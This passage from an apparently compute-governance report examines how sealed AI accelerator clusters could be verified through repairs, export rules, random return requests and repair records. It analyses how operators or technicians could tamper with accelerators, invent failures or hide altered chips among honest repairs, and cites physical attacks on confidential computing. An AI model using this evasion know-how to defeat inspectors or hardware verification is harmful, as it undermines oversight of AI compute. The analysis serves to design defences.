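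Shipping can take a long time, and failed units may also wait for repair. On the Microsoft platform that *SIGMA* describes, the outside repair firm's schedule was the main limit on repair time. While a unit waits, somebody could swap it for a cheaper dead accelerator in the same bag and copy the label. A dead chip cannot sign a message to prove its identity, so the receiving workshop would have to compare the unit with reference images taken when the original was enrolled. Aarne and Petrie propose secure tamper-evident packaging for shipments between factories, and returns could use the same packaging.

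A test on arrival shows that an accelerator doesn't work, but not that it can't be repaired. An operator could remove one small component from a circuit board, declare the accelerator dead and put the component back later. The operator would gain nothing from this if the chip were destroyed. Aarne and Petrie propose discarding failed devices in a verifiable way, for example at a trusted facility that destroys them. The facility would have to shred the processor and its memory, because a repair shop could still salvage an intact chip from a drilled or snapped circuit board.

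Refurbishment is cheaper than destruction but harder to control. If the accelerator's identity key is permanent, the repaired unit returns with the key that the verifier revoked. The manufacturer could install a new key, or the verifier could examine the unit and reinstate the old key with a new start date. Either way, the verifier's register should allow each identity to be active in only one place. If two devices then answered with the same key, the verifier would know that the key had been copied.

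### The maker's dilemma

Manufacturers examine returned parts to learn why they failed. They run electrical tests, X-ray the package and then cut it open. A tamper-responsive unit that disables its chip when opened may destroy the evidence of the original fault. The manufacturer would then take longer to correct a defect, and sealed sites would keep receiving accelerators that have it.

Examining failed H100s from Delta could show why the system's H100s have frequent memory errors. Cui and colleagues suggest that larger memory capacity, a lower signalling voltage and extra memory stacks, which make heat harder to remove, may contribute. Error logs alone are unlikely to separate these causes, and each would need a different remedy.

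Manufacturers can diagnose other defects without taking the part apart. Errors in the GPU system processor fell from about 400 per million GPU-hours on the A100s to 1.4 on the H100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute to better drivers and closer integration of the GPU with the CPU. A manufacturer could find much of what it needs to fix a driver in logs from sealed machines.

Designers could ease the dilemma by making the tamper response erase keys without damaging the chip. The manufacturer could then open a failed unit and study it, but a thief who opened a stolen unit would have a working accelerator that couldn't sign certificates. Disabling the chip would prevent this, but it would also keep the manufacturer from studying failed units.

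As a compromise, the manufacturer could open a few units in front of witnesses, after both sides had authorised suspending the tamper response, and destroy the rest unopened. Opening 30 of the site's 3,000 yearly failures, chosen at random, would give a 96% chance of finding at least one case of a defect that caused a tenth of all failures. This would not work for units too damaged to accept the command that suspends the tamper response. Manufacturers could also run the same accelerators in unsealed test machines and examine those that broke, but this would not reveal faults caused by the enclosure.

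### One part out, one part in

American export law already ties replacement parts to the return or destruction of the old ones. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the eCFR as of August 2026, lets companies export replacement parts without applying for a licence each time. It allows only one-for-one replacement, and only for equipment that reached its location lawfully. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier, and the replacement cannot improve the equipment's performance.

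The exception applies to AI chips too. The December 2025 version of *Part 740*, published by BIS, the US export control agency, bars most licence exceptions for controlled AI chips going to restricted destinations, but keeps this one. The exception does not cover smuggled H100s, because they were not exported lawfully. It does appear, as written, to cover A100s that reached China before the 2022 ban. But Reuters reports that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so other rules may prohibit this.

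Three details would matter for sealed clusters.

- **Destruction abroad.** Exporters of military items and of certain explosives detectors must keep records that include the type of repair, the location and a certificate that the old part was destroyed or returned. AI chips are not on that list, although general record-keeping rules still apply to them. Adding them would give a verifier a paper trail for every replacement.
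- **Spares.** Companies cannot use the exception to build up a stock of spares abroad. They can only refill a stock that was authorised with the original equipment. The hundreds of spare trays that a large site needs would have to be in the original licence.
- **Whole trays.** The rule treats a circuit board with components as a part, but not a major subsystem made of several such assemblies. A tray with four accelerators and two CPUs may be a major subsystem. If so, the stricter conditions for replacing whole equipment would apply, and these exclude equipment that has worn out from normal use.

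Nuclear safeguards are stricter about what counts as waste. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, safeguards on discarded material end when the agency, not the operator, determines that it is too diluted for any relevant use or practically irrecoverable. A separate category, retained waste, covers stored material that nobody can recover for now. When material moves between facilities, the sender and the receiver each record the quantity, and any difference appears in the accounts.

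An AI agreement could copy all of this. A broken accelerator in a locked store would be treated like retained waste, and only a shredded one would be removed from the inventory. The accounting should be easier than for plutonium, which processing plants handle as powder and solution, so measurement errors always leave a small discrepancy. Accelerators are separate, individually identifiable objects, so a discrepancy of one means that one accelerator is missing. However, a dead accelerator might become easier to recover when a repair shop learns a new technique, which does not happen with plutonium.

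### Random return requests

A verifier can also check the records by asking for accelerators that nobody has reported as broken. Avellar and Grunewald propose this for exported chips. The US export control agency would build a register of serial numbers and owners, pick numbers at random and order the owners to send in those chips. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office by an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL.

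The scheme relies mainly on the deadline, because an owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to get one back in time. Staff would check the chip against export records, look for replicas and swapped serial numbers, and return it. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection. The offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

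They argue, based on Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, that the programme would add only a small fraction to the swaps data centres already make. That depends on the number of requests, which they leave open. If half of an owner's 2,000 chips were missing, five requests would give a 97% chance of picking at least one missing chip. For a 95% chance, it would take 58 requests if 5% were missing and 277 if 1% were missing. The table compares these numbers with ordinary replacements.

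| Replacement rate per year | Ordinary replacements | Extra swaps per ordinary replacement, 5 requests | 58 requests | 277 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 9 | 0.56 | 6.4 | 31 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 3% | 60 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 9% | 180 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

At Delta's rate, even five requests a year would raise the owner's swaps by more than half. The requests would add proportionally less at higher rates. On IBM's Vela cluster, 2–5% of servers crashed each month. If each crash came from one bad accelerator, the owner would replace 3–7.5% of its accelerators a year, and five requests would add 3–8% to its swaps. But to catch an owner who had diverted only 1% of its chips, the agency would need more requests than there are ordinary replacements at every rate in the table.

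The agency could avoid this by treating all owners as one population, as a verifier could when it inspects for tampering. About 300 requests a year would be enough to look for a 1% loss overall, and most owners would never receive one. This would suit a general search for smuggling, but the agency would learn little about any particular owner.

A request is also more disruptive than a failure, because the accelerator may still be running a job and a technician has to remove it within two days. In a rack where technicians can only remove whole trays, three other accelerators would have to leave too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a reserve of chips that the agency could lend in the meantime.

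Sealed hardware would complicate this further. Requests suit sealed units that technicians swap whole, because the operator can send one without opening it, but the operator would first have to erase any secrets stored on it. Under a treaty between rivals, the operator might also refuse to take back a unit that had spent days in the other side's embassy, since the other side could have altered it. Sending requested units to a neutral workshop and permanently replacing them from a shared stock would avoid the problem of returns.

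An owner could claim that a requested chip has already failed and been scrapped. To rule out that excuse, the register has to record each failure when it happens, with the date and the location of the dead chip. An owner who reports a failure only after the request arrives should have to produce the chip.

### Records that would support a declared failure

A real failure usually leaves records in several systems. Cui and colleagues traced the memory error that kept an H100 server on Delta out of use for 19 hours. The server's system log recorded the error at 02:08:03, including the address of the fault. Eleven seconds later, the job scheduler, a separate program, recorded that the user's job had ended with an error. Delta also collected readings from every GPU once a minute.

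An operator who invented a failure would have to make all these records agree, which is not very hard if the operator controls every system involved. The guarantee processor should therefore sign its own copy of the errors, as it would before a supervised repair.

Logs are not enough in every case, because a chip that fails to boot produces little diagnostic data. Four of the six GPUs that Delta replaced had failed this way. For such chips, the verifier would depend on the last signed readings before the failure and on the workshop's later findings.

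The total number of failures is weaker evidence. GPU replacement rates differed by a factor of about three between two Meta clusters of the same design, so a site could overstate its failures by 10% without anyone noticing.

The workshop's results would be more revealing, because they would show how many "failed" accelerators actually worked. Some always will, because diagnosis is imperfect. Google's diagnostic system is right about more than 95% of the parts it identifies as faulty, so honest mistakes might account for up to about 150 working units in 3,000 returns. If a comparable site returned 300 working accelerators, chance would not explain the difference, and the verifier should ask for the signed errors for each one. An operator could still hide a few dozen working accelerators among the honest mistakes, but would gain nothing from them if the workshop kept or destroyed every unit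 it received.

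## Whether repair is the easiest moment to tamper

Whenever a failed accelerator leaves a site, someone has opened a machine and put a new part inside. The verifier should spend most of its inspectors' time on repairs if that is the easiest time to tamper, but not if tampering is easier at the factory, during the first installation or through the software.

### Why a repair is a good opportunity

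To get inside a sealed server, an attacker usually has to get past the seal without leaving a trace. But during a repair, an authorised person breaks the seal, and the inspector expects to find it broken. If the enclosure is tamper-responsive, the two sides switch off the response themselves.

Repairs also make unusual behaviour look ordinary. Technicians carry tools, pull out trays and handle loose components, which would attract attention at a server with no reported fault. Many of them also work for another company. The accelerator repairs in *SIGMA*, for example, depended on an outside firm.

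Alarms have a similar weakness. Google might treat a rack door alarm combined with an opened chassis as high-risk, but every honest repair inside a locked rack produces the same combination. A site with 25 repair openings a day would have 25 false alarms. If software silences each alarm that matches a repair ticket, a false ticket would also silence an alarm caused by tampering. If guards check the alarms by hand, they may learn to ignore them.

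An attacker could tamper with a replacement part before the repair, for example by spending weeks altering an accelerator in a laboratory. Installing it would take no longer than a legitimate repair, and the technician might not know about the alteration.

An operator can also choose when a repair happens by reporting a false fault or causing a real one. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly, so one more failure would not stand out.

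### What brief access can achieve

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory and sign evidence of what the machine is running. Even the machine's owner should not be able to read the data or fake the evidence. In 2025, the research projects Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections.

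The Battering RAM team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive information from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers believe that an attacker needs only a short time with the machine. They name data centre technicians, rogue cloud employees, law enforcement and people who handle memory modules during manufacture or shipping as possible attackers. Tampering could therefore happen in the supply chain as well as during repair.

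The TEE.fail attack affects newer servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that it takes three minutes and requires control of the core of the operating system. That requirement is an obstacle for a thief, but an operator already controls the operating systems on its own machines. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, because their confidential computing relies on the CPU's protections.

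A maintenance window of half a working day is far longer than three minutes. If a verifier relied on these features alone, a server altered during a repair could keep sending convincing evidence. A separate guarantee processor inside the seal would not depend on them in the same way, though nobody has tested one against an attacker with the same access.

Intel (2025) repeated after TEE.fail that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fully fixing Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changing the memory encryption hardware inside the processor. It also argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are safer, because the attacker has to install a device by hand. That should reassure a customer who trusts the guards, but it gives a verifier little assurance because the guards work for the operator.

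The 2025 projects were demonstrations, but criminals have used the same opportunity. Thieves posing as repair staff have altered or swapped card payment terminals in shops to steal customers' card details. Under the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, merchants must keep a list of their terminals with serial numbers, inspect them regularly, and check the identity of anyone who claims to be there to repair one. These rules make sense for a sealed cluster too, but they depend on the merchant wanting to keep false technicians out. A cheating operator would let them in, so someone from the verifier's side would have to do the checking.

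Nobody appears to have published figures on how often data centre staff tamper with hardware, during repairs or at any other time. Guo and Tomlinson call insider threats a critical risk and mention model theft, data poisoning and sabotage, but their discussion of insiders gives no rates. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare, because companies have reasons to keep such incidents quiet and staff who install an ordinary replacement part rarely examine it for alterations.

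### Why another moment may be better

Under supervised reopening, the operator announces each repair, two cameras record it, and the server has been erased, so it holds little to steal. An attacker who secretly opens a server at night must defeat a seal but does not have to explain anything in advance.

With 25 openings a day and a four-hour maintenance window, an average of about four of the site's 12,500 servers are open at any moment, few enough for even a small team of inspectors to watch.

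The first installation exposes many more servers a day to tampering than repair does. If builders filled the same site in six months, they would install almost 70 servers a day, nearly three times as many as technicians would open at the highest repair rate. At installation, the verifier also has no earlier record of a server to compare it with, so it could enrol an altered server as normal.

Adding protection to existing machines has the same problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest that engineers could retrofit guarantee processors and enclosures to accelerators already in use, but warn that this may need additional supply chain security. Retrofitting every server on the site would involve 12,500 openings, about the same number as four years of repairs if 3% of accelerators fail each year. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip would avoid the need to retrofit it, and would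 make it harder to divert chips before they have one.

An attacker in the supply chain could also reach more accelerators than one who waits for repairs. The site would receive 100,000 in the original delivery and about 12,000 replacements over four years, at a 3% annual failure rate. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, because demand has shortened development cycles. An attacker who altered a design or a batch in the factory would not have to visit any data centre.

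Some attacks need no physical access. *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*, a 2026 announcement from the University of Birmingham, describes an attack on Windows 11 computers that previously took a screwdriver and access to the machine. Researchers from Birmingham and Durham University carried it out entirely in software. Their result concerns personal computers with certain consumer memory modules, not AI servers. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors. Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious firmware can survive replacing both the operating system and the disk.

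### The routes compared

No study has compared these routes on the same hardware, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Route | Access needed | Machines reached | Chance of detection | Who controls the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Control of a design, a production step or the firmware | A whole batch or model | Low, unless somebody compares samples with the design in great detail | Manufacturer or its government |
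| Shipping and storage | Custody of the crates for hours or days | One crate to one shipment | Moderate, if both ends photograph the contents | Carrier or warehouse owner |
| First installation | Work in the hall before enrolment | Up to the whole site | Low without witnesses, because there is no earlier record | Operator and its builders |
| Secret opening between repairs | Ability to defeat the seal and avoid the cameras | As many as time allows | Moderate, because any unexplained opening is a violation | Attacker |
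| Repair | Hands on an opened machine, or control of the spare part | One accelerator to one rack per opening | High with a witness, low without one | Operator, who can declare or cause a failure |
| Software | A network connection or administrator's account | Every machine with the same flaw | Varies, since attestation can miss a stolen key | Attacker |

The easiest route for tampering depends on the attacker. A state that makes its own accelerators could build a weakness into every chip without waiting for hardware to fail. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges of relying on features inside AI chips. An operator that buys its chips from a rival country usually cannot reach the factory, so its main opportunities to tamper are during installation, repair and possibly warehouse storage.

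A dishonest technician working alone has even fewer options. Technicians usually cannot choose which shipment to open, but repairs give them a legitimate reason to open servers every week, so repair is probably the easiest moment for them to tamper.

Before machines are enrolled, installation gives an operator a better opportunity to tamper than repair does, because it covers more machines with less scrutiny. If the verifier watches the installation and enrols every machine, repair becomes the most convenient physical route left. Attacks through software or a flaw from the factory would still be possible, and watching technicians would not prevent them.

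### Altering 1,000 accelerators through repairs

Suppose an operator wants to alter 1% of a site's 100,000 accelerators, uses only repairs to do it, and can alter one accelerator each time an enclosure is opened. At 25 openings a day, the top of the range for accelerator replacements, altering 1,000 accelerators takes 40 days if the operator tampers during every repair and 400 days if it tampers during one in ten. At eight openings a day, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 3% a year, tampering during one in ten repairs takes almost three and a half years, close to the useful life of the hardware.

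These times fall sharply if an opening exposes more than the broken accelerator.

| Accelerators altered per opening | Openings needed | 25 openings a day, all dishonest | 25 a day, one in ten dishonest | 8 a day, one in ten dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the replacement only) | 1,000 | 40 days | 400 days | 1,250 days |
| 4 (one tray) | 250 | 10 days | 100 days | 313 days |
| 8 (one server) | 125 | 5 days | 50 days | 156 days |
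| 72 (one rack) | 14 | Under a day | 6 days | 18 days |

Kokolis and colleagues expected racks like Nvidia's GB200 to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. If the seal also surrounds the whole rack, the bottom row applies. That row is a worst case, because opening a rack's door does not give easy access to everything inside. The accelerators sit in 18 trays. To reach those in the 17 trays not being repaired, a technician would probably have to pull each tray out, and clearing the coolant alone takes about five minutes per tray, or 85 minutes in total. The rack would be offline during that time and a witness would notice, but a technician working alone at night might have enough time.

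A slow attack is also easier to catch. With 300 perfect random inspections spread over a year, inspectors have about an 81% chance of finding an altered accelerator before the 400-day plan finishes, a 15% chance with the 40-day plan, and about a 2% chance with the six-day plan. A rack-sized enclosure therefore lets the attacker finish sooner as well as reach more hardware.

Inspectors can also use the repair list to narrow their search. If one repaired accelerator in ten is altered, checking 29 from the list gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered accelerator. Getting the same chance from random checks across the whole site would take about 300 checks, even once the operator has finished altering 1,000 accelerators. The operator could alter only one repaired accelerator in a hundred, which would raise the number of checks needed from the list to about 300. But at 25 openings a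 day, it would then take 11 years to alter 1,000 accelerators.

This advantage holds only if the inspectors examine everything the opening exposed, not only the new part, and can recognise the alteration. It also disappears if the operator opens machines without recording it, so the list of opened machines has to come from the enclosures or the cameras.

### What repair records could show

Real failures are unevenly spread because some servers keep breaking. Kokolis and colleagues looked for these "lemon nodes" in Meta's two research clusters and found 40, or 1.2% of one cluster and 1.7% of the other. The number of repair tickets was among the best signals for identifying them, but servers had to be observed for a long time to tell the bad from the unlucky. More than 85% of the servers they identified failed a hardware test.

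*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. One server lost contact with a GPU twice within about a month, and another did so three times in ten months. The paper recommends treating repeated failures on a server as a better warning than the severity of any single failure.

An operator that invented failures to reach as many accelerators as possible would choose a different server each time, because returning to the same server gives access to the same eight accelerators. Few servers would then fail repeatedly. If 3,000 failures a year were spread at random across 12,500 servers, about 300 servers would fail at least twice in a year. A real cluster with some bad servers should have more repeats than that, so a site with fewer would deserve a closer look. The operator could avoid suspicion by inventing repeat failures too, but it would then reach fewer accelerators.

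Counting repeats would not catch a careful operator, because 300 false repairs among 3,000 would hardly change the count. The verifier would learn more by checking individual repairs.

One check on a repair is whether the reported fault needed a technician. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) analysed maintenance tickets for more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance. Of these tickets, 41% were for hardware faults, 46% for software faults and 13% for problems with the facility or environment. If a ticket is for a software fault but the enclosure's sensors record an opening, the operator should have to explain the opening.

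The verifier could also run its own diagnosis. The model that Wen and colleagues built at Google finds faulty parts and estimates how likely technicians are to take each possible action in a given situation. A verifier with a similar model could check test results signed by the guarantee processor and flag openings that those results did not justify. In Google's trial, automated diagnosis covered 93.9% of cases on H100 machines and 82.8% on a newer TPU platform. Expert technicians would handle most of the rest, so a cheating operator would try to hide its false repairs among them. Out of 3,000 repairs a year, inspectors would have about 180 to review by hand on H100 machines, or 520 on the TPUs.

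Warning signs before a failure are less useful. ByteDance selected four types of GPU fault with plausible warning signs in the sensor data, such as high temperature. But when Lablup compared 751 measurements before ten GPU failures, no single measurement stood out consistently. A failure without warning is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Repair times would be of little use for detecting tampering either. Google's system reduced the average repair time on H100 machines by 18.3%, but even with 225 repairs the standard error was 7.6 percentage points. Legitimate repairs vary so much in length that a few extra minutes spent altering a server would not stand out.

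Repair records contain honest mistakes. Wen and colleagues mention that technicians sometimes record the wrong action, and that when they reseat several parts at once, nobody can tell which one was faulty. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) linked replacement logs by serial number and location to follow 14,344 GPU positions month by month. The researchers first had to resolve overlapping installation and removal records and account for GPUs that staff had moved and reused. The study shows that it is feasible to track every GPU through years of replacements, but a verifier that treated each mismatch as evidence of cheating would make many false accusations.

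Current tickets also leave out information the verifier needs. The ByteDance tickets record the affected GPU, the type of fault, when it occurred and sometimes when staff closed the ticket. For a sealed cluster, each ticket should also name the person who opened the machine, list the serial numbers of the parts installed and removed, and link to the camera footage. The verifier could then check whether a few technicians handled an unusually large share of the repairs that its own diagnosis did not support.

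To stop repeated repairs from serving as an excuse for access, any server that needs a third accelerator replaced within a year could be taken out of the cluster and examined instead of returned to service. Few servers would need that many replacements by chance, and Meta already removes "lemon nodes", servers that fail repeatedly, to improve reliability.

### A contest between the routes

A direct comparison of tampering routes would do more than further argument to settle which is easiest. Baker and colleagues already list red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker, among the work that verification proposals need. Organisers could give a red team a sealed test cluster, a fixed budget and the goal of altering 1% of the accelerators. The team could use any route, including delivery, installation, repairs and software. A second team would run and inspect the cluster without knowing which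 route the attackers had chosen.

A test cluster of 1,000 accelerators would have only about 30 replacements a year at a 3% failure rate. The organisers would have to cause extra faults, perhaps 300, to give the attackers enough honest repairs among which to hide their tampering. They should run the contest once with a witness at every repair and once without, and record the cost of each altered accelerator and whether the inspectors found it.

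Factory attacks are harder to include in a red-team exercise, because manufacturers are unlikely to let the red team alter their production lines. The organisers could imitate such an attack by slipping altered accelerators into the original delivery.

If the attackers preferred repairs even with witnesses present, designers would have a strong reason to avoid opening enclosures on site. If witnesses led them to target the installation or the software instead, extra inspectors at repairs would add little, and the money would be better spent on watching the first enrolment and testing the firmware. In the meantime, operators could contribute evidence by reporting, anonymously if necessary, each case of altered hardware they find and the stage at which they think it was altered.
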